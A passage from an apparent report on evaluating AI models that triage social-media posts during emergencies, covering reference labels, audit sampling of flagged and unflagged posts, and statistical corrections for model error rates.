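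When two models rate the same post differently, at least one of them departs from the chosen standard. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models trained on similar text or on the same reviewers' judgments can make the same mistake. Before replacing one model with another, a moderation team should compare their answers post by post and have an analyst read the urgent cases where they differ.

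### Why the results can't be ranked

Chou and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, which suggest how much models have improved. Kumar and colleagues tested five early language models on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic. The proprietary models were 70% to 73% accurate, and the open-weight Llama 2 was 63% accurate. Kolla and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 744 Reddit posts, and it missed more than half of the violations.

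| Comparison | Items | Reference label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's tests, quoted by Harrison Dupré | Not published | Not published | 13% fewer mistakes than people, 10% more violations found |
| Barnoy | 10 AOL comments | One professional decision on each | Agreement on 6 of 10 |
| Chou and colleagues, rudeness | 1,306 Bluesky posts | Bluesky's label | 84% to 91% agreement |
| Chou and colleagues, intolerance and threats | Posts with unanimous human labels | The unanimous label | Specificity 98% to 100%, sensitivity as low as 72% |
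| Kumar and colleagues, proprietary models | 10,000 comments | Labels from an earlier study | Accuracy 70% to 73%, sensitivity 73% to 86% |
| Kolla and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 744 Reddit posts | Set by how the researchers built the dataset | Specificity 92.3%, sensitivity 43.1% |

Models probably improved, but the rise from about 70% to about 90% in the last column doesn't measure how much. Chou and colleagues make the same comparison between their 84% to 98% across all three tests and Kumar and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different posts, rules and labels, so an unknown part of the gap comes from differences between the tests.

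The GPT-3.5 result shows how badly a ranking can go wrong. Of its 744 posts, 144 broke a rule, so its accuracy was

$$\frac{0.431 \times 144 + 0.923 \times 600}{744} \approx 83\%.$$

The model's accuracy is higher than the 70% to 73% in the row above, but it caught only 43% of violations, while the others caught at least 73%. Its accuracy is also barely higher than the 81% that a program would score by never flagging anything. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and acceptable posts, the model would score 68% and rank last.

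The reference labels also differ between studies. Kolla and colleagues wrote 47 of the violations themselves and had GPT-3.5 generate another 61, so the model was partly evaluating its own output. They assumed that 600 popular posts broke no rules. Matching that assumption differs from matching a paid moderator's decisions. The paid moderators may also have had more context than the researchers who read Bluesky posts.

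The studies in the table test whether a model can tell if a post breaks a rule, but not whether it can judge severity, which triage also requires. A model could be excellent at the first task and still place a threat behind 300 insults in the review queue. The MIT pilot did test severity, but on only 10 incidents.

### What a decisive test would need

A fair test would give the same posts, with the same context, to the model and to ordinary moderators working at their normal speed. A separate panel of senior reviewers would then label every post without seeing either set of answers. The posts should be sampled at random from the platform, including ones nobody flagged, and should be newer than the model's training data. An outside organisation should hold the panel's labels so the company can't adjust its model to them.

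The test also has to be large, because a 13% difference is small in absolute terms. If moderators are wrong on 10% of posts, the model is wrong on 8.7%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of posts needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of posts on which exactly one of the two is wrong. If both are wrong on 4% of posts, then $d$ is 10.7% and the test needs about 5,000 posts. That covers one language. Separate answers for 20 languages would take about 100,000, which is a lot of reading for a panel and very little for a company of Meta's size.

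Urgent content needs its own sample because it is rare. Suppose moderators catch 80% of urgent posts and the model catches 88%, with 76% caught by both. About 200 urgent posts would be enough to detect that difference, but if only 1% of the desk's posts are urgent, the panel would have to read 20,000 random posts to find them. It would be more efficient to use several different tools to search for posts that look dangerous, grade those alongside a smaller random sample, and weight the results to match the normal stream. Using the tested model as the only search tool would leave out the urgent posts it misses.

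The evaluation should report full tables of counts for each language and severity level, with the moderators' errors beside the model's. The platform should set its error penalties before anyone sees the results.

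## What can serve as ground truth during an emergency?

A panel of senior reviewers can give a spam post much the same label this week or next year, but the facts about the road post change while people are still grading it. A label that fits at four o'clock may not fit at five, and the best-informed label is available only months after the desk needed it.

### One rumour, four labels

The table follows the road post to an invented ending.

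| When | Label | What people know by then | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:05 pm | First analyst's grade | The police account lists the road as closed, and the post has three shares | High |
| 5:30 pm | Adjudicated grade | Five analysts have split three to two, and a senior reviewer has read their reasons | Urgent |
| Two days later | Verified facts | Officers reopened the road at 3:40 and closed it again at 4:50, when the water rose | True when posted, false within the hour |
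| Seven months later | Inquiry | A driver drowned there at 5:10, 15 minutes after a relative sent her a screenshot of the post | Dangerous |

Only the first grade arrives in time to move the post up the queue. It is one analyst's hurried judgment, and three of the five analysts would have chosen a different grade. Its advantage as a reference label is that the analyst couldn't have known the outcome when assigning it.

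Adjudication catches slips, but here it came 20 minutes after the driver died. The reviewer may also have had information at 5:30 that the first analyst lacked at 4:05, such as a report of a car in the water. In that case, the change from high to urgent doesn't show that the first analyst judged badly.

Verified facts can show whether the claim was true, but they don't settle whether the post was harmful. A desk that treats true claims as harmless would record this post as a false alarm. Whether the claim was true also depends on the time in question, because the post was accurate when its author wrote it but wrong when the driver read it.

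An inquiry provides the most direct evidence of harm, but inquiries are held only after somebody has died, so they don't cover rumours that everyone ignored. They also have the other weaknesses of using outcomes as a standard.

### Why a desk should keep two grades

A desk needs separate reference labels to test judgement and usefulness. For judgement, the reference should be the best grade anyone could have given on what people knew at the time. For usefulness, meaning whether the flags pointed to the posts that mattered, it should be the final grade, given everything the desk has since learned.

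Grades based on what people know at the time can differ a lot from the final grades. Suppose 100 posts deserve an urgent grade on the information available that day. Later, 40 of them turn out to be dangerous and 60 harmless, while 10 other posts that had looked ordinary also turn out to be dangerous. A model that flagged exactly those 100 posts made no errors given the information available. Measured against the final grades, however, its sensitivity is 80% (40 of the 50 dangerous posts) and its precision is 40% (40 of the 100 flagged posts).

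No model could have done better from the same information, so the remedy might be a phone line to the police rather than a better model, because the line would change what the desk knows at four o'clock. If the model had also scored badly against the grades from the time, the desk would have reason to look at the model first.

If a desk keeps one column of labels and overwrites a grade whenever a fact-check comes back, the model's score depends on how fast the fact-checkers work. Suppose checks come back for 50 of the 100 flagged posts, and 20 of those stay urgent. With the 50 unchecked posts still marked urgent, the model's precision is 70%. The next month is identical except that the fact-checkers work faster and finish 90 posts, of which 36 stay urgent. Precision falls to (10 + 36) / 100, or 46%.

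Mixing the labels also introduces hindsight. If a supervisor lowers the road post's grade because the road turned out to be open at four o'clock, analysts learn to wait for confirmation, and any model trained on their corrected grades learns the same bias. After a drowning, both learn instead to treat every rumour about a road as urgent.

To avoid this, the desk can save a file when it grades a post, containing the post, its thread, its share count and whatever the authorities had published by then. Weeks later, analysts who don't know how events turned out can carefully grade the post from that file. The final grade goes in a separate column with its own date.

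### A harms model with a tool for each stage

Fact-checkers have tried something close to this. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a method for judging whether a false claim could do specific harm, such as injury, violence or damage to a business. A passing emotional reaction doesn't count. The user has to show two things, that claims of this kind have contributed to such harm before and that the conditions for it exist now. Three questions then follow in order:

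1. Would the claim, if believed, leave people with a substantially false understanding?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?
3. Can those people act on it, and do they want to, either now or after hearing it repeated?

The number of people who must believe a claim before it causes harm depends on the kind of harm. Thousands of people must act before a boycott hurts a large company, but a single believer in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory carried out the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant. For a few harms, nobody has to believe the claim, as when someone uses a false headline as bait to spread a computer virus.

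Cunliffe-Jones and researchers from Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact turned the questions into two tools. The first has seven questions for choosing which claims to check. Its answer is provisional because the team doesn't yet know whether the claim is false, so it resembles the grade given at the time. The second has 14 questions and is used after the fact-check. It draws on more information, but its result is still a forecast because it assesses what a claim could do, not what it did.

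CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports on a six-month trial in 2024. CAMRI is a research institute at the University of Westminster, where Cunliffe-Jones was a visiting researcher. The three organisations applied the second tool to 100 false claims. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the trial independently and found that the first tool helped users notice harmful scenarios they had missed and drop unimportant claims quickly. They also found that different people and organisations had difficulty applying the model consistently. CAMRI's account includes no agreement statistic such as kappa or alpha, so the severity of this problem is unclear.

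There is little evidence that the forecasts come true. Authorities in France and Britain were investigating the consequences of two claims that the trial had rated as potentially harmful, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the claims it rated harmless were harmless. The 250 claims used to develop the model can't test it, because Cunliffe-Jones derived its three questions by comparing those that had done harm with similar ones that hadn't. Fact-checkers in the Middle East have since tried the model, and a study for the UK AI Security Institute is using it on AI-generated misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones lists an independent comparison of the model's forecasts with real-world outcomes as a goal for 2026.

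A flood desk would also have to change the first question. If a fact-checker finds that the police had reopened the road, the model records the post as accurate, with no potential to do harm as misinformation. That is reasonable for an organisation that corrects false claims, but not for a desk that sorts posts by danger.

### Checking only what the model flagged

The Wisconsin researchers advised keeping a record of every claim the model assesses, including those it rates harmless. Many desks don't do this, since it seems natural to spend an analyst's time on the posts that look dangerous.

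At the invented desk, analysts read the 280 flagged posts and find 80 urgent ones. Nobody sees the 20 urgent posts the model missed, so the desk counts only 80 urgent posts that day and measures the model's sensitivity as 100%. A model that flagged only 40 of the 100 urgent posts would also score 100%.

Precision is still 80 / 280 because it depends only on flagged posts. But every harmless post the analysts read was one the model had wrongly flagged, so measured specificity falls to zero.

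A second model helps a little. If the desk also reads everything that another model flags, and that model finds eight of the 20 posts the first one missed, the first model's measured sensitivity falls to 80 / 88, or 91%. That is still too high because it leaves out the 12 posts that both models missed.

The Incident Streams track at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had this problem on a larger scale. From 2018 to 2021, the track asked research groups to build systems that sort tweets from disasters by topic and priority. From 2020, paid assessors read only the tweets that at least one system had ranked near the top of one of its lists. In *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*, Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff (2022) acknowledge that important tweets might never have reached an assessor, and that a system that found one would get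 no credit for it. They were most worried about content peculiar to one disaster, because systems are most confident about messages that resemble those from earlier disasters.

In 2021 the assessors labelled about 2,555 of an average 34,742 tweets per event. When the organisers had them read further down the systems' lists, scores generally fell, but the order of the systems barely changed. Labelling only the tweets near the top of the lists may therefore be enough to choose between the systems that supplied them, but it may also overstate how well they all perform.

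The remedy is to have people read some of the unflagged posts as well. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, did this for the first step of their study, in which GPT-5.2 decided which Reddit posts were relevant. Two people labelled 200 posts, including ones the model had rejected. Seven of the model's nine errors were relevant posts it had rejected, so a check of the accepted posts alone would have found only the other two. The check still couldn't detect relevant posts that the original keyword search had not retrieved.

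### What emergency studies used as the truth

None of the main studies of emergencies and conflicts kept both a grade assigned during the event and a final grade. Each relied on one kind of label, so that label's weaknesses also affect the study's results.

The Incident Streams assessors graded each tweet low, medium, high or critical. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff explain in *Incident Streams 2020* that high and critical tweets need prompt or immediate review by an emergency manager, and they give new threats and calls for evacuation as examples of critical information. The final collection held 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 events.

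These labels record how important a tweet seemed to someone reading it later. One of the track's 25 topics is for things the responder already knows, and an assessor working long after a flood has to guess what those were. Some grades also look odd. *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) merges the top two levels, and its examples from that group include a retweet about a church mission offering help after the Nepal earthquake and a warning of a wall of water coming down Boulder Canyon, which an emergency manager would surely want to see sooner.

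The track's early findings are now mostly of historical interest. According to *TREC Incident Streams*, the paper on the 2018 edition, over 10% of the labelled tweets contained information responders could act on. Systems at the time were fairly good at identifying news reports and sentiment, but poor at identifying requests for search and rescue.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) used adjudicated human codes as ground truth to test 46 model configurations on 150 interview transcripts about unmet needs in a refugee camp. Two experienced coders independently identified each speaker's main need, such as food, medical treatment or physical safety, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. Given the same task, 32 of the 46 configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the settled codes, and the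 best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922.

Marston and colleagues conclude that several models are about as reliable as experienced coders, but their figures suggest a gap. The two coders disagreed on eight of the 150 transcripts (5.3%). If the lead researcher sided with one of them each time, the average coder differed from the final code on four transcripts (2.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from it on 7.4%. However, the coders had a good codebook and plenty of time. Marston and colleagues point out that many aid organisations have neither, so the models may well be more reliable than the coding done in the field.

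The average also hides how well models identify the needs that matter most for triage. At least 13 of the 14 models that the researchers examined closely had disproportionate trouble with physical safety, which people often describe indirectly. Several models also treated discrimination as a shortage of whatever service the person had been refused, so someone turned away from a clinic because of their ethnicity appears in the data as needing medicine.

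The transcripts weren't real, for good ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, wrote them from outlines that specified the main need. Each transcript therefore had an intended answer, unlike those from a real emergency, but the study still used the coders' reading as the reference label. It would be useful to know how often the coders' labels differed from the intended answers. The study is a preprint, all the transcripts are in English, and it comes largely from KoboToolbox, which has built AI coding into its own survey platform.

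Verified event records can serve as ground truth. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) used records from ACLED, a project that documents political violence and verifies its entries in several stages. Models read ACLED's description of an event in Nigeria or Cameroon and assigned one of six types, including battle, protest and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models matched ACLED's event type for 62% to 70% of events in Cameroon and 65% to 79% in Nigeria. Two models that the researchers had trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94% to 97%.

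The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Gemma, one of the general-purpose models, classified up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the reverse mistake. Adding phrases that cast an actor as illegitimate also changed up to 67% of the general-purpose models' answers for Cameroon and 34% for Nigeria.

These tests show how a model classifies an event after researchers have investigated it and written it up. Because the write-up contains facts that triage staff don't yet have during an emergency, the tests don't show how the model would grade the first confused post from a village.

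A verified record can also be slanted, and a model that copies the record will copy the slant. In the Nigerian sample, one of the two specially trained models labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi call this actor bias in the model, but at least 25 points of the gap were already in ACLED's labels. The model disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of 1,000 events, half of which involved state forces, so its errors would account for less than six points even if they had all widened the gap. A test that treats ACLED's labels as the truth can't show whether state forces attacked civilians less often in these events or ACLED's sources were less likely to report it when they did.

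### Language and local knowledge

A language model may grade the urgency of the same emergency differently in English than in the language of the people in danger. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, a paper for a June 2026 conference on crisis information systems, Ticona and Anastasopoulos used software to translate 100 short disaster scenarios from English into 29 other languages. They then asked Meta's Llama 3.2 to grade the urgency of each version on a six-step scale. The model graded a gas leak in a residential area as critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic.

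Unlike in those examples, the urgency grade usually rose when translation changed it. In the 14 languages in which Llama gave a usable answer at least 80% of the time, it raised about half of the scenarios that it had graded medium in English to high. In the other languages, it often refused to answer or gave an answer that wasn't on the scale.

The translations are partly at fault. The Chinese version of the gas leak reads more naturally as a leak of "atmosphere", so a grade of medium may be fair for the text the model received. A desk could separate translation errors from the model's own errors by having a fluent speaker correct the translation, then checking whether the model's grade changes.

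Ticona and Anastasopoulos contrast Llama 3.2 with eight native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, whose grades they describe as consistent across languages. Each speaker graded half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. The overall mix of grades was similar, but two-thirds of the scenarios graded very low in English were graded low in translation, and a few fell from critical to not urgent. Different people graded the two versions of any one scenario, which also weakens the evidence for consistency. The speakers were graduate students, not crisis responders. Llama 3.2 is also a small, old model that officially supports eight languages, so the result is little evidence about the strongest current models, but it does show why a desk should test each language separately.

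Knowing the language isn't enough either. In the India–Pakistan study, GPT-5.2 labelled about 305,000 Reddit comments from six crises. Khare and colleagues report its agreement with the coders' labels next to the coders' agreement with each other, both as kappa:

| What they labelled | Coder and coder | GPT-5.2, where both coders agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing (for example, as a security or a humanitarian matter) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
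| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Stance toward India | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Stance toward Pakistan | 0.58 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.2's column leaves out all the comments the coders disputed, which are the hardest, so the model's apparent lead over the coders on every row may not hold for the full set. Khare and colleagues call its figures upper bounds. On framing, a reviewer settled every dispute, and the model's kappa against that full set is 0.71, about the same as the coders'. On sentiment and stance, GPT-5.2 had itself voted on the disputed comments, so it can't be scored fairly on the full set.

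More worryingly, the model agreed more with the coder who knew less about the region. The first coder read Hindi and Urdu and knew the region's politics, while the second read only English and used Google's translations for the rest. On framing, sentiment and stance, the model's kappa was 0.65 to 0.74 with the second coder and 0.54 to 0.60 with the first. Language can explain little of the gap, because only seven comments in each sample of 250 contained any Hindi or Urdu. Most comments were in English and full of local references. Khare and colleagues suggest that the model, like the second coder, lacks regional context. The second coder may also have followed the written rules more literally, as a model tends to.

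If the first explanation is right, a desk could hire two analysts from outside the region who agree closely with each other and with the model, while all three miss the same threat. When a local analyst is the only one to dissent, the desk should therefore ask what she saw, even if the majority is large.

GPT-5.2 was also poor at separating factual claims from opinions, questions and jokes. It found only one of the 14 factual claims in the coders' reference set, a weakness that matters to anyone tracking rumours.

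### Stored cases from past emergencies

The facts of a past emergency are already known, so a desk can test a model on it without waiting for an inquiry. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six models on tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, which paid crowdworkers had sorted by topic. Those models are now obsolete, but their pattern of errors is a useful warning. GPT-4o mislabelled 24% of urgent requests as volunteering or donation efforts. The GPT models did best on earthquakes and worst on floods, and all six models did worse on disasters in countries where English isn't the native language. A desk that tested the GPT models only on past earthquakes would have overestimated how well they handle floods.

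A new emergency can also be unlike anything in the archives. When the Incident Streams track added COVID-19 in 2020, the tweets had a different mix of topics and priorities from those about earlier disasters. Buntain and colleagues report that training on the earlier disasters still improved systems' performance on COVID-19 tweets.

Archives have gaps too, and the missing content may be what a triage desk most needs. Of the 432,495 comments under relevant posts in the India–Pakistan study, moderators or Reddit had removed the text of 72,148, or about 17%. If they mostly removed the worst content, a model tested on the rest is judged on milder and easier material than moderators saw. The gaps were also uneven. Including comments that users deleted themselves, text was missing from 27% of comments in the Pakistan-aligned community and 17% in the India-aligned ones.

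A model's training data can include the outcome of the emergency it is being tested on. Recent training text, for example, probably includes accounts of where the water came down in the 2013 Colorado floods and who died. Evaluators can easily withhold the outcome from human analysts, but not from a model already trained on it. They can look for the effect by comparing the model's scores on emergencies from before and after its training data ends, although the two groups will differ in other ways. Changing the place names might help, but it would also remove the local knowledge that the test should measure.

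The best stored cases are probably the ones a desk saves during a live emergency, before anyone deletes the posts. Each would hold the file as it stood when it was graded, the analysts' first grades, and the facts once they are known. Some cases should be posts that nobody flagged. The desk would then test the next model on cases from each new emergency before the model's developers can train on them.

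## How many cases must people check each day?

Cases saved from past emergencies show how well a model graded posts then, but a desk also needs to know whether today's grades are accurate. If analysts checked a random sample of the day's 10,000 posts, they would have to read about 6,000 to find the 60 or so urgent ones needed for a useful estimate of the share the model catches. A random sample of 200 would contain about two urgent posts on average, and none on 13% of days. Two posts are too few to tell whether the model catches 80% of urgent posts or 50%.

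### How rare severe posts are in practice

A prevalence of 1% is realistic. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, with a range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Finding the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample took 60,000 labels. If a model caught 80% of those 31, the margin of error on that 80% would still be about 14 percentage points either way.

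Detection models did badly on this sample, with an average precision (a summary of precision across all possible thresholds) of 9.4%, compared with 40% on datasets that academics had put together. Tonneau and colleagues found that the models ranked many tweets that were offensive but not hateful near the top. Such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. Some of the gap arises because precision is lower when the target cases are rarer. The desk's model, for example, would have a precision of 98% instead of 29% on a test set where half the cases were urgent. Still, to catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million in English that day.

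Those were small, public models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested four commercial models on tweets containing words such as "smack", which can mean heroin or a slap. Only 28 of 5,895 "smack" tweets were about opioids. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets and was right about 25, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72 and found 27 of the 28. Working out what one word means is probably easier than separating hatred from insult, and the models were scored against one researcher's labels. Because only 28 tweets were relevant, GPT-5's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 72% to 98%.

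### Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately

It is better to divide the day's posts into groups, called strata, and sample them at different rates. For example, analysts might audit 100 of the 280 flagged posts and 300 of the 9,720 unflagged ones. The desk mixes the two so that analysts grade each post without knowing whether it was flagged.

Each audited post then stands for others that nobody audited. A flagged post has a weight of 280 / 100 = 2.8, and an unflagged post has a weight of 9,720 / 300 = 32.4. If the analysts find $u_F$ urgent posts in the flagged sample and $u_N$ in the unflagged sample, the estimated number of urgent posts that day is

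$$2.8\,u_F + 32.4\,u_N.$$

The flagged half works well. It puts precision at 29%, give or take about seven points. The unflagged half has to find some of the 20 posts the model missed, and on 53% of days it finds none. Taking the 80 urgent flagged posts as known, the possible results look like this:

| Missed posts in the sample | Share of days | Estimated missed posts | Estimated sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
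| 0 | 53% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 32 | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 65 | 55% |

The model's sensitivity is 80% on each of these days, but the audit's estimate is never 80%. A manager who saw only the estimates would think the model was perfect on most days and very poor on some of the others. When people check 300 posts and find no misses, the 95% confidence interval still includes up to about 96 missed posts, so sensitivity could be as low as 45% on a day when the estimate is 100%.

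Leaving out the weights can distort the results even more, as the opioid study shows. For the word "lean", which can mean a codeine drink, GPT-4 labelled about 58,300 tweets as unrelated to opioids. The researchers checked a random 1,284 of these and found seven that were about opioids. They also checked every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related, called unsure or failed to process. Adding up the counts without weights gives 199 tweets caught and 37 missed, a sensitivity of 84%. The reported F1 score of 0.631 matches these raw counts.

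But each of the seven represents about 45 tweets, so GPT-4 probably missed around 318 in that group alone. The weighted sensitivity is about 36%, with a plausible range of 23% to 56%, and F1 falls to about 0.42. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that labelling everything might slightly change their results, but for this word the change would probably be large.

### Getting more out of the same reading

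The simplest improvement is to pool several days. Over 14 days, the desk audits 4,200 unflagged posts and finds eight or nine missed ones on average. In about 95% of two-week periods, it finds between four and 14, which puts estimated sensitivity between 71% and 90%. That is precise enough to be useful if the model and the content stayed about the same over the two weeks. If the model got worse yesterday, 13 of the 14 days of data would predate the change.

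Days also aren't fully independent. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. They average the results over seven days and warn that the variance of that average is larger than it looks by a factor of

$$1 + 2\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{7}\right)\rho_\ell,$$

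where $\rho_\ell$ is the correlation between estimates that are $\ell$ days apart. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and it halves with each extra day, the factor is about 2.4. A week of data is then worth about three independent days. (A desk that checks the figure against an alarm limit every day also needs a test designed for repeated looks.)

The other improvement is to look where the missed posts are likely to be. Suppose 720 of the unflagged posts scored just below the model's threshold, and that 15 of the 20 missed posts are among them. The other five are somewhere in the remaining 9,000. The desk can divide its 300 unflagged audits in different ways:

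| Audits near the threshold | Audits elsewhere | Days with no missed post found | Standard error of the estimated 20 missed posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random across all 9,720 | | 53% | 25 |
| 100 | 200 | 9% | 18 |
| 280 | 20 | Almost none | 48 |

Moving some of the audits towards the threshold halves the variance, which is as good as reading twice as many posts, but moving nearly all of them makes the estimate much worse, even though analysts then find missed posts almost every day. Each of the 20 audits that remain elsewhere has a weight of 450, so finding a single missed post there adds 450 to the estimate.

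Pinterest's system samples in a similar way, favoring posts with many views and a high risk score. For three policies, this multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by six to 11. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score.

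Clever sampling may not help a desk much, though. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) cites a proof that, for one class of estimates, continually steering labels towards uncertain items is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. The gain in the table also depends on most missed posts being close to the threshold, which they won't be if the model is confidently wrong about a whole type of threat.

### Correcting the model's own count

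The dashboard needs the number of urgent posts, and the model's 280 flags are nearly three times the true 100. An old formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the model's known error rates to work backwards. With $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $p$ for prevalence, as before, the share of posts that the model flags is

$$f = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

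$$p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

On the desk's day, this turns 2.8% flagged into 1% urgent:

$$p = \frac{0.028 + 0.9798 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9798 - 1} = \frac{0.0078}{0.7798} = 0.01.$$

The formula is useful because its error rates can come from an older set of labelled posts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it still works when prevalence changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When the flood worsened and the desk's flags rose from 280 to 358, the formula gave the correct prevalence, 2%.

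Small errors in specificity also change the estimate a lot. If the desk assumed a specificity of 97.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%, and at 98.5% it would be 1.7%. Even if specificity is measured on 1,000 labelled non-urgent posts, an estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine many model predictions with a few trusted labels. The desk starts from the model's count and subtracts the average error that analysts find in a sample:

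$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat y_j - y_j\right).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the model flagged post $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ is 1 if the analysts graded post $j$ urgent and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of all $N$ posts that the model flagged, 2.8%. The second is the model's overcount in the $n$ audited posts. The model wrongly flags 200 posts in 10,000 and misses 20 urgent ones, so it overcounts by 180, or 1.8 percentage points. So on average, the method gives the correct 1%.

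There is also a tuned version, PPI++, which trusts the model only as far as it deserves. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as the analysts' average plus an adjustment:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

The bracket compares the model's flag rate across the whole day with its flag rate in the sample. If the sample contains too few flagged posts, the formula raises the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. The best $\lambda$ for the desk is about 0.28.

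The table compares these methods when the desk is limited to 400 blind grades. The margins are 1.96 standard deviations, calculated from the desk's true numbers. Real intervals would be lopsided because a count can't fall below zero.

| How the desk uses 400 grades | Margin around 100 urgent posts |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | ±180 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered | ±141 |
| Random sample, ignoring the model | ±96 |
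| Random sample, PPI++ | ±84 |
| 100 flagged and 300 unflagged, weighted | ±53 |
| 100 flagged, 100 near the threshold, 200 elsewhere | ±40 |

Two of the corrections, Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference, are worse than ignoring the model. The model makes 220 errors on a day with 100 urgent posts, so its raw flags add more noise than information. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the table shows the same ordering. How the desk draws its sample matters more than which formula it applies afterwards. Weighting flagged and unflagged posts separately uses the same information as PPI++, so a desk that already does this gains little from adding PPI++.

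### What breaks the corrections

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates today as it did on the labelled posts. Suppose the worse flood brings 200 urgent posts in unfamiliar wording, and sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The desk, still using 80%, would estimate 149 urgent posts. If sensitivity stayed at 80% but the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 3%, the desk would estimate 323.

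Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it assesses. When a language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions, its Youden's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both could confidently pick the wrong model as the more accurate. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. A desk should therefore measure J separately for each language before using one correction across languages.

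Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about how good the model is, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals were valid where those of an earlier method weren't. It does require a random sample from the stream being measured, or a sample with known weights. Posts that analysts happened to look at are unsuitable, and so are posts from last month. For example, if the desk subtracted the calm day's overcount of 1.8 points from the flood day's 3.58%, it would estimate 178 urgent posts instead of 200.

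Both methods also assume that the analysts' grades are correct, and errors matter a lot among unflagged posts. If analysts wrongly call one in 300 harmless posts urgent, the audit produces about one false find a day. Each false find adds 32 posts to the estimated number missed, enough to lower an estimated sensitivity of 80% to about 61%. A second analyst should therefore grade every urgent find without knowing the first grade. The second analyst should also grade some posts that the first dismissed, because rechecking only the finds would bias the estimated sensitivity upward.

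### Copies of the same post

During an emergency, many posts are copies of others. Suppose the day's 100 urgent posts are 20 different messages with five copies each, and the model rates every copy of a message the same way. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of how many posts the model missed today. But the 100 posts provide only 20 independent tests of how it will handle tomorrow's messages. If the model caught 80% of them, the margin of error for its sensitivity on new messages is about 18 percentage points, instead of the eight it would be with 100 different messages.

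The desk can group near-identical posts before sampling, have analysts grade one from each group, and record how many copies there are. It should always include very large groups, because missing one could change the whole day's count. To calculate a confidence interval for new messages, it should resample whole groups instead of single posts. The grouping software should be set to merge posts cautiously, because "The road is open" and "The road is open, says a fake post" are nearly the same text but need different grades.

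### Dividing the analysts' hours

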